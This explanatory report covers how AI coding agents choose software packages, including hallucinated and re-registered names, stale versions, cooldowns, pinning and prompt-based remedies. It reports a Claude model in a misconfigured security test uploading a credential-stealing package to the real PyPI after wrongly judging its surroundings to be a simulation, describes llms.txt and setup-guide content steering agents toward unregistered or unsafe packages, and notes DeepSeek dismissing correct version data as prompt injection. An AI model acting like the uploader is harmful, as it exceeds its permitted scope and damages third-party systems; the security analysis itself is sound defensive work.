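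### What happens when someone re-registers a deleted name?

Names of deleted packages may be rare in models' answers, but each one can be more dangerous than an invented one because old tutorials still recommend the package, old manifests still list it, and some computers may install it automatically. Whoever registers the name next can reach all of those users.

After the left-pad incident, npm restricted authors' ability to delete packages that others depend on. PyPI lets authors delete their projects, and someone else can then register the name. In 2024, the owner of a Python package for the website monitoring service Pingdom deleted it. A new owner registered the name and later released a version with malicious code.

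An attacker can sometimes take over an abandoned package without waiting for its deletion. In 2022, an attacker bought the expired email domain of the maintainer of ctx, a small Python package. The attacker then reset the maintainer's password and published versions of ctx that stole access keys. Checking that the package exists, or that it has been on PyPI for years, would not have revealed the problem.

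The studies of invented names do not measure how often models recommend packages that someone else has re-registered. Such a package looks valid in a registry check, so it would not count as a hallucination.

### When the documentation has the wrong name

Churilov did not test agents that can look things up, but notes that retrieval might eliminate hallucinations. An agent that finds a package's name in its official documentation doesn't need to invent one. But documentation can contain a package name that nobody has registered.

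In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes finding such an error in July 2025. The official instructions for MikroORM, a JavaScript database tool, told users to run a command that downloads a package from npm and starts it, but the package did not exist. If an attacker had registered the name, anyone following the instructions could have run the attacker's code.

A larger study in 2026 tested whether agents would install packages from this kind of documentation. According to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 websites of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies for llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, which are guides to a website for AI agents. They found 8,265 files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered package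 or web domain.

The researchers registered a handful of these names and published test packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The signals listed the programs that had started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

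TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed and abandoned packages, human error, and AI-written documentation as possible reasons for the unclaimed names. Some of the names were therefore probably stale, but the stale information was in a company's documentation and not only in a model's memory. Neither account gives the number of the 120 files that involved packages rather than domains, or the number of installations that came from agents.

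The react-codeshift case combines the two problems. A model invented the name, but agents that later read the copied skill files could have taken it from there. An invented name can therefore keep spreading even if newer models stop producing it.

### How much danger follows?

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented (1.1%) had a registered package about six months later. One was an npm package that contained malware, which npm then removed. Two others were empty, and one of those was openly declared as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22.

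Some of these registrations may have nothing to do with AI. Models invent sensible names, so a developer might choose the same one for a new project by coincidence. Measuring how often this happens would require tracking similar names that models had not invented, which Churilov's study did not do.

On 30 April 2026, Churilov mistakenly uploaded the list of invented names shared by all five models to a public repository, where it remained until 7 November. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names was registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names.

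This is weak evidence that publication is safe. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. Attackers also don't need a published list, because they can collect names directly from the models.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a victim installing malware because a model invented a package name. Aikido reports that react-codeshift harmed nobody. Spracklen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other projects came to depend on it, so the attack is at least feasible.

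The closest thing to a real attack came from an AI model. Sophos describes a misconfigured security test in which Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it. On one of them, the code stole credentials and used them to move further into a company's network.

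That case shows how quickly a package under a newly claimed name can do damage, though it is not strictly slopsquatting, because the missing name came from the document. It also shows why download counts are a poor measure of how many people an invented name has fooled, because the system where the code stole credentials was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages from PyPI to analyze them.

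## How dangerous is an old version, and is the newest one safer?

Human developers left old packages in their projects long before coding agents existed, and researchers have measured what followed.

### Outdated packages in human projects

*Measuring Dependency Freshness in Software Systems* (Cox, Bouwers and colleagues, 2015) used a benchmark of industry projects to score how outdated each system's packages were, then compared the scores with known vulnerabilities. Systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. Sharma and colleagues cite this result to show the security risk of stale versions.

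We would expect some of this correlation even if old code were no worse than new code. An old release has had more time to collect advisories, and the fixes are normally in newer releases. Teams that neglect updates may also neglect other security work. The study counted known flaws, so it doesn't show that outdated systems had four times as many break-ins.

*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) reports that Kula and colleagues (2018) analyzed the manifests of 4,659 Java projects on GitHub and found that 81.5% used outdated dependencies. That percentage doesn't measure how old the packages were. Developers told the researchers that updates were boring, low-priority work for their spare time.

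Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, studied tens of thousands of its customers' applications for its *State of DevSecOps* report (2026). The median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. For Java, the median was 492 days. Companies that don't pay for a package scanner may be further behind.

An agent that writes a version from memory can start with a longer lag than that. The median version GPT-5.4 chose in PinTrace was almost two years old when OpenAI released the model. Sharma and colleagues contrast this with human projects, where packages go out of date gradually because developers forget to update them.

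People also publish software with packages that are already old, so the contrast is not absolute. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye) found that more than 60% of the Java projects studied pinned at least one package to an old version even though a newer one was available when the project made its own release.

Routine updates can also remove flaws that nobody has announced. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* cites an analysis of 1.9 million libraries, which found that projects that stopped using a vulnerable version usually did so more than 200 days before anyone published the vulnerability. But the newest release can contain undisclosed flaws too. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that the median time between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and publication of the flaw was about 71 months.

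### From a listed flaw to a break-in

An attacker can usually exploit a listed flaw in a particular program only if the program runs the flawed code, the attacker controls the input that triggers the flaw, and that input can reach the program.

The June 2025 advisory for `requests` shows how much this can matter. It concerns `.netrc`, a file in which users can save their logins for other computers. By default, `requests` looks in this file for a login that matches the address it is about to contact. Suppose the file holds a login for `build.example`, and an attacker supplies this address:

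`http://build.example:@evil.example/`

The real destination is `evil.example`, because everything before the @ sign is a user name and an empty password. But `requests` 2.31.0 cut the address at the first colon and treated `build.example` as the destination. It then sent the login for `build.example` to the attacker's computer.

A chat service that fetches a preview of every link its users post could be at risk from this flaw, but only if the server has a `.netrc` file and the attacker knows or guesses the name of a computer listed in it. A script that downloads exchange rates from one fixed address would not be at risk, because an attacker doesn't choose the address. PinTrace would count both programs as equally vulnerable.

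Researchers can estimate how often the first condition holds by tracing which functions a program calls. In a 2023 study of Maven, Mir and colleagues found that about a third of packages depended on a vulnerable package, directly or through other packages, but fewer than 1% had a chain of calls that led to the vulnerable code. This analysis can miss calls that a program sets up only while it runs, so the true share may be higher. The study covered published packages, so results for finished applications may differ.

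Datadog instead examined exposure, lowering the scores of vulnerabilities rated critical if, for example, the service was not in production or not open to the internet, or if exploitation was unlikely. Only 18% remained critical, though the share was 49% for PHP and 2% for Microsoft's .NET. Datadog did not check whether the programs called the flawed functions, so the 18% does not measure reachability.

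The danger also depends on the type of flaw. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, sorted the flaws in the 924 known-vulnerable versions that agents chose in pull requests. The most common type, at 11%, was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code in other visitors' browsers. Such a flaw may be serious in a public website but irrelevant in a program that never produces a web page. The study did not test whether the flaws were reachable.

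These results suggest that most vulnerable versions an agent chooses will not lead directly to a break-in. But a harmless flaw can become exploitable when the code changes, even if the manifest doesn't. This could happen if a developer later asks an agent to add link previews to the exchange-rate script. When a compatible fix exists, upgrading is also often easier than proving that an attacker can't reach the flaw.

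### When the newest release is the dangerous one

Malicious code that runs during installation can do harm even if none of those three conditions is met. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish malware as a routine update to a trusted package.

On 8 September 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and 16 other npm packages after tricking their maintainer with a fake security email. Together, the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions contained code to redirect cryptocurrency payments made in a web browser, and were available for about two hours.

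On 31 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript web client. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker used a compromised npm account and added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

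During those hours, an agent that ran `npm install axios` could have installed the trojan, while one that pinned an older version from memory would have avoided it. Installing packages without specifying a version, which kept them up to date in Sharma and colleagues' tests, therefore also carries a risk.

Very early adoption is common among human teams too. Datadog found that half of organizations had used a library within a day of its release. Among those that used npm, 1.6% had used at least one malicious package version in the past year.

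Update bots, which propose new versions automatically, can spread a bad release quickly. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study of Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, in which 56.2% of the configured schedules checked for updates daily. Other automated tools merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests.

An old version number doesn't always protect against a new attack. In March 2025, an attacker compromised a popular GitHub action called tj-actions/changed-files and moved its existing version tags to malicious code. Workflows that named an old version then ran the malware. An attacker could do the same to the tags that agents wrote from memory. Naming a commit hash instead of a tag prevents this, because a hash identifies one exact state of the code. But 71% of organizations in Datadog's data never used a hash for any action.

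### Waiting a week

A cooldown is a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for some days. The delay gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware before most users install it.

*package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports the main evidence for waiting about a week before installing a new version. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks through software packages and found that in eight, attackers had less than a week to reach users. The sample is small, and it probably overrepresents attacks on well-known packages, where people notice malware quickly.

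Some malware stays available much longer. XZ Utils 5.6.0 was public for almost five weeks before anyone noticed its backdoor. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites an older study in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Many of those packages imitated the names of popular ones and had few users who might have noticed a problem. A one-week cooldown therefore offers much less protection for an obscure package than for axios.

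Waiting to install a new release works as long as someone inspects the package in the meantime. Malware can be discovered even if every user waits, because security companies scan new releases as they appear. Aikido spotted the chalk and debug attack this way.

#### How projects use cooldowns

Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot. GitHub released the cooldown setting in July 2025, and 135 of the projects (9%) had adopted it by the end of April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days.

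The popularity of seven-day cooldowns doesn't show that seven days is the best choice. Many projects added a cooldown after a warning from a security checker such as zizmor, which by default flags any cooldown shorter than seven days. GitHub later chose three days as Dependabot's default. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't show that either period is optimal.

Several package managers, including npm, uv and pip, can also enforce a delay, or cooldown, on new releases. This matters for agents because a Dependabot setting has no effect when an agent runs an installation command itself. *package managers need to cool down* reports no finished cooldown for Go and no discussion of one for Maven.

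Even a correctly configured delay can fail if it counts from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so code committed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day check. Whoever makes a commit can also set its date.

#### The cost in delayed patches

A cooldown can delay security fixes along with malware. In December 2025, React's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-55182, that let attackers run code on many servers built with React. Attackers began exploiting it within hours. A strict seven-day cooldown would have blocked the fix during the most dangerous week.

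Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot's security updates skip the delay, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it automatically when the installed version has an advisory. These exceptions depend on an advisory, so if maintainers release a fix before publishing one, the tool delays the fix like any other update.

Tanaka and colleagues did not measure how long cooldowns delayed fixes, but *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how quickly Maven projects adopted security releases. Projects that had configured Dependabot to propose every new version took a median of 10.4 days, while projects with evidence only of Dependabot's security updates took a median of 73.2 days.

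Adding a week to the first figure would give 17.4 days, still less than a quarter of the second. Regular updates with a cooldown may therefore deliver many fixes sooner than waiting for advisories. But the two groups may differ in other ways, because teams that configure regular updates probably maintain their projects more actively.

### Pinning against floating

The manifest determines whether a project can install a new release, and a cooldown determines how soon. A floating entry in the manifest is a version range that accepts new releases automatically.

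Many security practitioners recommend pinning because it stops a malicious update from entering a project automatically. A survey of 17 experts and 134 developers, cited by He and colleagues, ranked pinning among the three most cost-effective protections against attacks through packages. But two academic studies from 2025 recommend against pinning direct dependencies, the packages that a project names in its own manifest.

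#### A simulated year of pins

He et al. took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub. They simulated what npm would have installed at five dates over about a year, first with the original manifests and then with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version named in its original range.

| Average per project | Original manifest | All direct dependencies pinned |
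|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable dependencies | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Floating entries among all packages | 432 | 428 |

Pinning increased the number of known-vulnerable dependencies by 27% but reduced the number of floating entries by only 1%. The median GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones. Pinning the direct dependencies does not stop the transitive ones from updating to new releases.

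In large projects, pinning can even increase the number of floating entries. Suppose a project pins a package at 1.2.0, but another dependency needs at least 1.3.0. npm then installs both versions, and the extra copy may bring in more packages with floating entries.

He and colleagues estimated how this effect depends on *n*, the number of packages in the project, including transitive ones. Pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating entries (plus one) by approximately

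−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*)

This means about 12% fewer floating entries with 100 packages, but about 6% more with 1,000. The effect changes direction at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many. The result is specific to npm, since most other package managers allow only one version of each package. It also measures places where a malicious update could enter, not actual attacks.

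#### Some ranges are worse than pins

In *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025) followed 16,094 dependencies of leading npm, PyPI and Cargo packages over time. They estimated how quickly each kind of manifest entry led to an outdated or vulnerable version. They counted a version as vulnerable only if a fixed one was available.

The table shows their hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the event happened at half the rate seen with pins, and 2 means twice the rate.

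| What the entry accepts | Example | Becoming outdated | Becoming vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version (pin) | 1.2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| New patch releases | 1.2.x | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| New minor and patch releases | 1.x | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Any later release | >=1.2.0 | 0.01 | No cases |
| Releases between two limits | >1.2.3, <4.0.0 | 0.62 | 2.69 |

Entries that accepted any later release did best, partly because of how the study defined a vulnerable version. These entries normally allow a fix as soon as it exists.

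The narrower ranges did worse than pins on vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues point out that maintainers often fix only one major version. For example, the maintainers of the JavaScript package dset fixed a flaw in version 3.1.2 but not in the 0, 1 or 2 series, so a range that accepts only version 2 never receives the fix. This explains why a narrow range may be no better than a pin, but not why it would be worse. Projects that use narrow ranges may differ in other ways, such as which packages they choose or how often they update them.

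#### What the dispute depends on

He and colleagues assumed that nobody updated the pins during the year. Advocates of pinning often assume that someone will update them. *Dependency pinning*, a guide from the makers of Renovate, another update bot, recommends using pins with a bot that proposes each new version for review, though according to the guide this can produce a lot of work, such as "10 new Pull Requests each day".

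A project that maintains its pins can have current packages and control when they change, but a neglected pin keeps it on an old version. Agents that write pins from memory create a situation close to the one He and colleagues simulated, because the version may already be old and nobody may have planned to update it.

Both studies recommend floating entries with a lockfile, which lets new releases enter the project only when someone updates the lockfile. A cooldown is still needed, because an agent that creates the first lockfile an hour after an attack may record the malicious version. A lockfile also can't correct an old pin in the manifest.

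### A simple model of risk by age

A simple mathematical model can compare the risk from malware in new releases with the risk from known flaws in old ones. **All its numbers are illustrative.** Let *a* be the age of the chosen release in days. The model measures both risks in the same arbitrary points of expected harm.

Suppose a brand-new release carries 20 points of malware risk, and this risk halves every three days as people find and remove malicious releases. About a fifth then remains after a week, which roughly matches the two attacks in ten that Woodruff's count leaves. Suppose also that the risk from known vulnerabilities starts at zero and grows by one point every 30 days. The total is

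risk(*a*) = 20 × 2^(−*a*/3) + *a*/30

| Age of the release | Malware risk | Known-flaw risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 7 days | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 21 days | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 180 days | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 480 days | 0.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The last row represents a version about 16 months old, which matches GPT-5.4's median lag at its knowledge cutoff. It avoids the 4 points of malware risk that remain in a seven-day-old release but adds almost 16 points of known-flaw risk. The version recalled from training is therefore safer than one published a minute ago, but nearly four times as risky as one that has passed a seven-day cooldown.

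If a new release started with more than about 80 points of malware risk, the 480-day-old version would be safer than the seven-day-old one. Even then, a 30-day-old release would total only about 1.1 points, far below the 480-day-old version's 16. Almost all the benefit of waiting comes in the first few weeks, so someone worried about malware has reason to choose a longer cooldown, but not to accept a version that is many months old.

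Under a seven-day cooldown, the package manager installs the newest release that is at least seven days old, which may have been public for several weeks. If a package is rarely updated, its latest version may be more than a year old, and age alone is then weak evidence of whether it is safe.

The model's smooth lines also don't show sudden changes in risk. An advisory can make a version dangerous overnight, as happened with React, and the safest choice may then be a fix released an hour ago. The right version therefore depends on current advisories as well as age. An agent required to always use the latest release would install that fix, but on another day it could install a malicious version of axios.

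## Why do agents sometimes reject correct information newer than their training?

Giving an agent current version numbers helps only if the agent uses them. Sharma and colleagues repeated their sixty tasks with a guard that blocked stale versions and gave the agent the latest version number. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes mistook this correct information for an attack.

### Real releases that looked fake

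DeepSeek expressed suspicion in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 of 30 Maven runs. In one Maven run, it wrote that version 2.5.252 of H2, a Java database, "doesn't sound real", although H2 has used similar numbers for years, such as 2.2.224. In a GitHub Actions run, it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to get an agent to follow it as an instruction.

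Version 7 of `actions/checkout`, one of the actions in these tests, did exist. GitHub (2026) released it on 18 June. Some workflows run with a project's passwords and keys, and attackers have exploited them by submitting pull requests whose code the workflows then run. Version 7 added protection against common forms of this attack, so an agent that rejects it may leave a project less safe.

The suspicion usually did no lasting harm. It led DeepSeek to keep an old version in only two runs. In another run, DeepSeek checked the guard's suggestions against GitHub's official tags, found that they matched, and accepted them.

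An agent may also pass over a newer version without suspecting an attack, as DeepSeek did with the MySQL connector. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes how agents similarly keep setting up projects with entire tools that their makers have retired. There seems to be no published count of how often agents revert a newer version that a person has already put in a project.

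### Three explanations for an unfamiliar version

A version that an agent doesn't recognize may have been released after its training. It may also be a typing error, another model's invention, or something an attacker wrote. The agent can't use its memory to tell these cases apart, because its memory contains no record of the version in any of them.

The guard's suggestions for GitHub Actions were especially hard to judge because they identified each release by its commit hash, a 40-character string that looks random. A model can't have learned the hash of a release made after its training, and a false hash looks just like a real one. This may be why DeepSeek treated suggestions as suspect more often in GitHub Actions than in Maven, where the guard suggested ordinary version numbers.

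### When do models believe what they read?

Researchers call a disagreement between a model's memory and the text in front of it a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from two other kinds of conflict, and a coding agent can meet all three:

- **Context against memory:** the guard gives version 7, but the model remembers version 4.
- **Context against context:** Maven Central lists one version as the latest, but an outdated search index lists another.
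- **Memory against memory:** the model can describe an advisory when asked, but still writes the vulnerable version.

In experiments, models usually follow the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which models 96% of the time accepted fluent passages that contradicted their memory. In its own tests with a single passage, four of the five models followed the passage in at least 94% of cases.

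*Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when a passage was less plausible. This tendency would normally protect a model from false claims, but plausibility depends on what the model has already learned. If a model remembers version 4 as the current release, version 7 may seem implausible even though it is real.

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found that when information from a tool conflicts with a model's memory, the model may favor either one, depending on the conditions. These studies used general questions rather than package versions, so their rates don't predict how often a coding agent will reject a new release.

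### Does telling a model the date help?

An agent should account for the months since its training ended and expect unfamiliar versions, but models don't always do this. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Karpathy had left web search off, and the model accepted the date after he turned it on.

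A harness can put today's date in the model's instructions, but this may not change all of the model's assumptions. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as current by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, so the year at which it switches to "is" or "will" reveals an implicit current year.

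Stating a different year in the prompt changed the models' direct answers in 94.6% of cases, but changed the implicit year, measured by verb tense, in only 1.7%. Further training on text with shifted dates moved the implicit year to the target in one of eight models. An agent might therefore correctly report that it is October 2026 but still expect package versions from a year earlier. The study doesn't establish this, because it tested small, older models and didn't measure expectations about software.

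The implicit year was usually close to the end of the training data, with an average error of about ten months across 13 models. Cheng and colleagues' method, applied to Wikipedia text, was off by an average of 2.7 years for the same models. For OLMo-7B, whose training data ended in early 2023, verb tense indicated 2022, but the Wikipedia text indicated early 2020. A model can apparently have a fairly recent sense of the year while older text still dominates what it remembers.

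In tests described in *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), wrong dates such as 1941 and 1963 made some of Meta's Llama models refuse questions or dispute the date. Objecting was reasonable, because the models' standard instructions also gave a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Other model families with similar instructions did not lose accuracy in this way.

#### Unfamiliar dates in Anthropic's security tests

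In misconfigured security tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It took the 2026 calendar date as proof that its surroundings were staged, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Another model in the tests wondered whether it was in a "future-dated" copy of the internet.

Besides the dates, another cause was that both models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that their reasoning was biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

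### How far does a model's knowledge really reach?

Whether a release is too new for a model to know about depends on when the model's knowledge actually ends, which may differ from the stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this endpoint with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. It plotted each model's accuracy by month and found the first month in which accuracy had fallen to a steady low level.

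| Model | Stated cutoff | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | April 2025 |

The stated dates are fairly accurate for most of these models. The largest gap is for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its date ranged from March to June across repeated samples of the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff.

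A model's knowledge can become sparse well before its training cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. The model could therefore be unfamiliar with a release from early 2026, even though it came out before the cutoff.

If DeepSeek's knowledge of software ends at about the same time as its financial knowledge, version 7 of `actions/checkout` was released just as that knowledge ended. But Li and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek from 17 October, and Sharma and colleagues may have used an earlier one.

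The result for Qwen3.5-397B supports the earlier doubt about the training cutoff PinTrace used for that model. If the cutoff were April 2025, the model's median version lag would be about 22 months instead of 31, and the share of its CVEs that were public before the cutoff would probably be lower than the reported 91%.

Models do not reliably report their own training cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoffs models reported with the developers' dates and with test results. Claude Sonnet 4 reported April 2024, but Anthropic's date was January 2025 and the latest drop in the model's measured knowledge was in December 2024. DeepSeek V3 reported September 2023, but its cutoff as measured by the test was July 2024.

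### Did the model or the harness make the difference?

Claude Opus 5.5 received the same kind of suggestions as DeepSeek and applied them without voicing suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how each harness presented the guard's message.

Claude Code labels such a message as hook feedback, which its built-in instructions tell the model to treat "as coming from the user". OpenCode returned the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying the guard as the source. DeepSeek therefore received an unexplained instruction inside a tool's output, which is how a prompt injection would appear.

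This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because both the model and the harness differed. Opus might also have trusted the message in OpenCode, and DeepSeek might have doubted it in Claude Code. A difference in knowledge is a less likely explanation, since Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is also June 2026.

Opus may also have had doubts that the researchers couldn't see. They chose a harness that supports DeepSeek partly because DeepSeek's written reasoning is useful for understanding an agent's decisions. If they had less of Opus's reasoning to read, they could have missed suspicion that didn't affect its actions.

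Text from hooks can also trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection if it is worded like a system command. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of using it. Anthropic therefore advises developers who use hooks to add background information to write it as plain facts, such as "The deployment target is production". Whether Claude uses a message could depend on its wording as well as its label.

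Other research is mixed on whether presentation matters. *Three Regimes* cites controlled experiments in which models followed assertive text more often, but also a study of real documents that found almost no such relationship. A direct test would run both models in both harnesses and change only the label on the message.

### Trust, suspicion and the registry

An agent that accepts everything it reads will accept an attacker's instructions along with new releases. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers edited a project's setup guide to send agents to an untrusted registry, a misspelled package or a version with known flaws. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would prevent some of these attacks, but it would also keep the agent on the versions it learned in training.

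*MemToC* (2026) tests how well models handle this trade-off by asking them 542 factual questions, giving them a correct tool result in some cases and an incorrect one in others. A model that always follows the tool does perfectly in the first group and fails in the second, so measuring only how often a model follows new information doesn't show whether it can tell correct results from incorrect ones.

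An agent can often verify a package version by checking the official registry. If it can confirm independently that the version exists, as DeepSeek did with GitHub's tags, it doesn't need to decide whether to trust the guard's message.

| What the unfamiliar version might be | What the registry shows | What the agent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A real new release | The version and its release date | Whether it suits the project and has known flaws |
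| A mistake or an invention | No such version | Which version was meant |
| An old release that an attacker recommends | The version and its release date | Whether it has known flaws |
| A malicious release | The version and its release date | Whether the code is safe |

The registry check therefore works well against invented versions but poorly against malicious ones. Both the axios trojan and Claude's malicious package were in official registries. Anthropic believes the security scanner that leaked its credentials to Claude had treated PyPI packages as safe to install.

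The agent must also choose where to check a claim. If it follows a link in the suspicious message, an attacker can supply both the claim and the evidence for it. Even an official service can be out of date, like the Maven search index that misled DeepSeek.

GitHub can serve a commit from someone else's copy of a project under the original project's name, so an attacker's commit may appear to belong to `actions/checkout`. Before trusting a commit hash, the agent therefore has to check that one of the project's own release tags points to it, not just that the commit exists.

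An agent without network access can't make these checks. It can still tell the user that the suggested version is unfamiliar and may be newer than its training, which is more accurate than saying the version doesn't exist.

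## How far does instructing, informing or retraining the model help?

The easiest remedy for bad version choices is to ask for better ones in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this in PinTrace, and also gave the models current information. Other researchers have restricted what a model can write or retrained it, mostly to stop it from inventing package names.

### Asking for safe versions

Wang and colleagues repeated their main test with an added instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs. As before, the models wrote versions in comments and had no tools. In two other conditions, the researchers gave the models safe version numbers, first alone and then with descriptions of each package's functions. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

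| Model | No help | Told to avoid CVEs | Given safe versions | Given safe versions and functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% | 16.4% |
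| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 26.6% |

The instruction made very little difference. The largest improvement was 2.2 percentage points, for GPT-5.4, and four models did worse. With only one answer per prompt, changes of a point or two may be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse by 4.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, and the study doesn't explain it.

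Some models did respond to the instruction. On the 724 tasks that came with tests, the share of answers that installed and passed the type checker rose from 16% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 33% to 60% for Kimi K2.5. These models apparently wrote different versions, or left more of them out, without making safer choices overall. Part of Claude's increase may be due to the vulnerable Django and Flask releases that the researchers filled in for missing versions.

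Wang and colleagues think that models can't connect a version number to its CVEs while writing code. To follow the instruction, a model would have to recall which advisories apply to each package and which release fixed each vulnerability, because the instruction doesn't include this information.

Telling a model to prefer the latest stable release has a similar weakness if the model works from memory, because it may remember an old release as the latest. An agent with tools can follow that instruction by running a command such as `uv add`. Telling an agent to add packages through the package manager and never type a version itself may therefore work better. PinTrace could not test this because its models had no package manager.

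### Giving the model a safe version

Version anchoring means giving the model a looked-up safe version for each package before it writes code. In the PinTrace trial, a program chose the newest release with no known CVE, or the one with the fewest known CVEs if every release had at least one. Exposure fell to between 10.9% and 27.6% of tasks, depending on the model.

Some exposure remained because 8.67% of the packages had no clean release to recommend. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models added packages that were not on the list, because more than 8.67% of every model's package uses were still vulnerable. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one counts packages and the other counts uses, and a single popular package with no clean release could raise the share of uses by itself. But the conclusion is probably right, because the accepted Stack Overflow answers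 import 1.6 packages on average, while every model used more than two per task in the original test.

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which packages a model will choose, so a prepared list might miss more of them. The list also goes out of date. The researchers used the same February 2026 advisories to choose and grade the versions, which gives the best possible result, but the March 2026 advisory against `requests` would have required an update within weeks.

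#### Fewer broken installations

Anchoring also made the code much more likely to install and pass the type checker. On the tasks with tests, 79% to 92% of answers did both, compared with 16% to 77% before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests on 46% of tasks, up from 7%. GPT-5.4, whose remembered versions already installed in most cases, fell from 49% to 47%.

The before and after figures cover slightly different tasks. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have counted only 630 of the 724 tasks under anchoring. The missing tasks can't explain the improvement, because even if Claude had failed all 94, 79% of its answers would have installed and passed the type checker.

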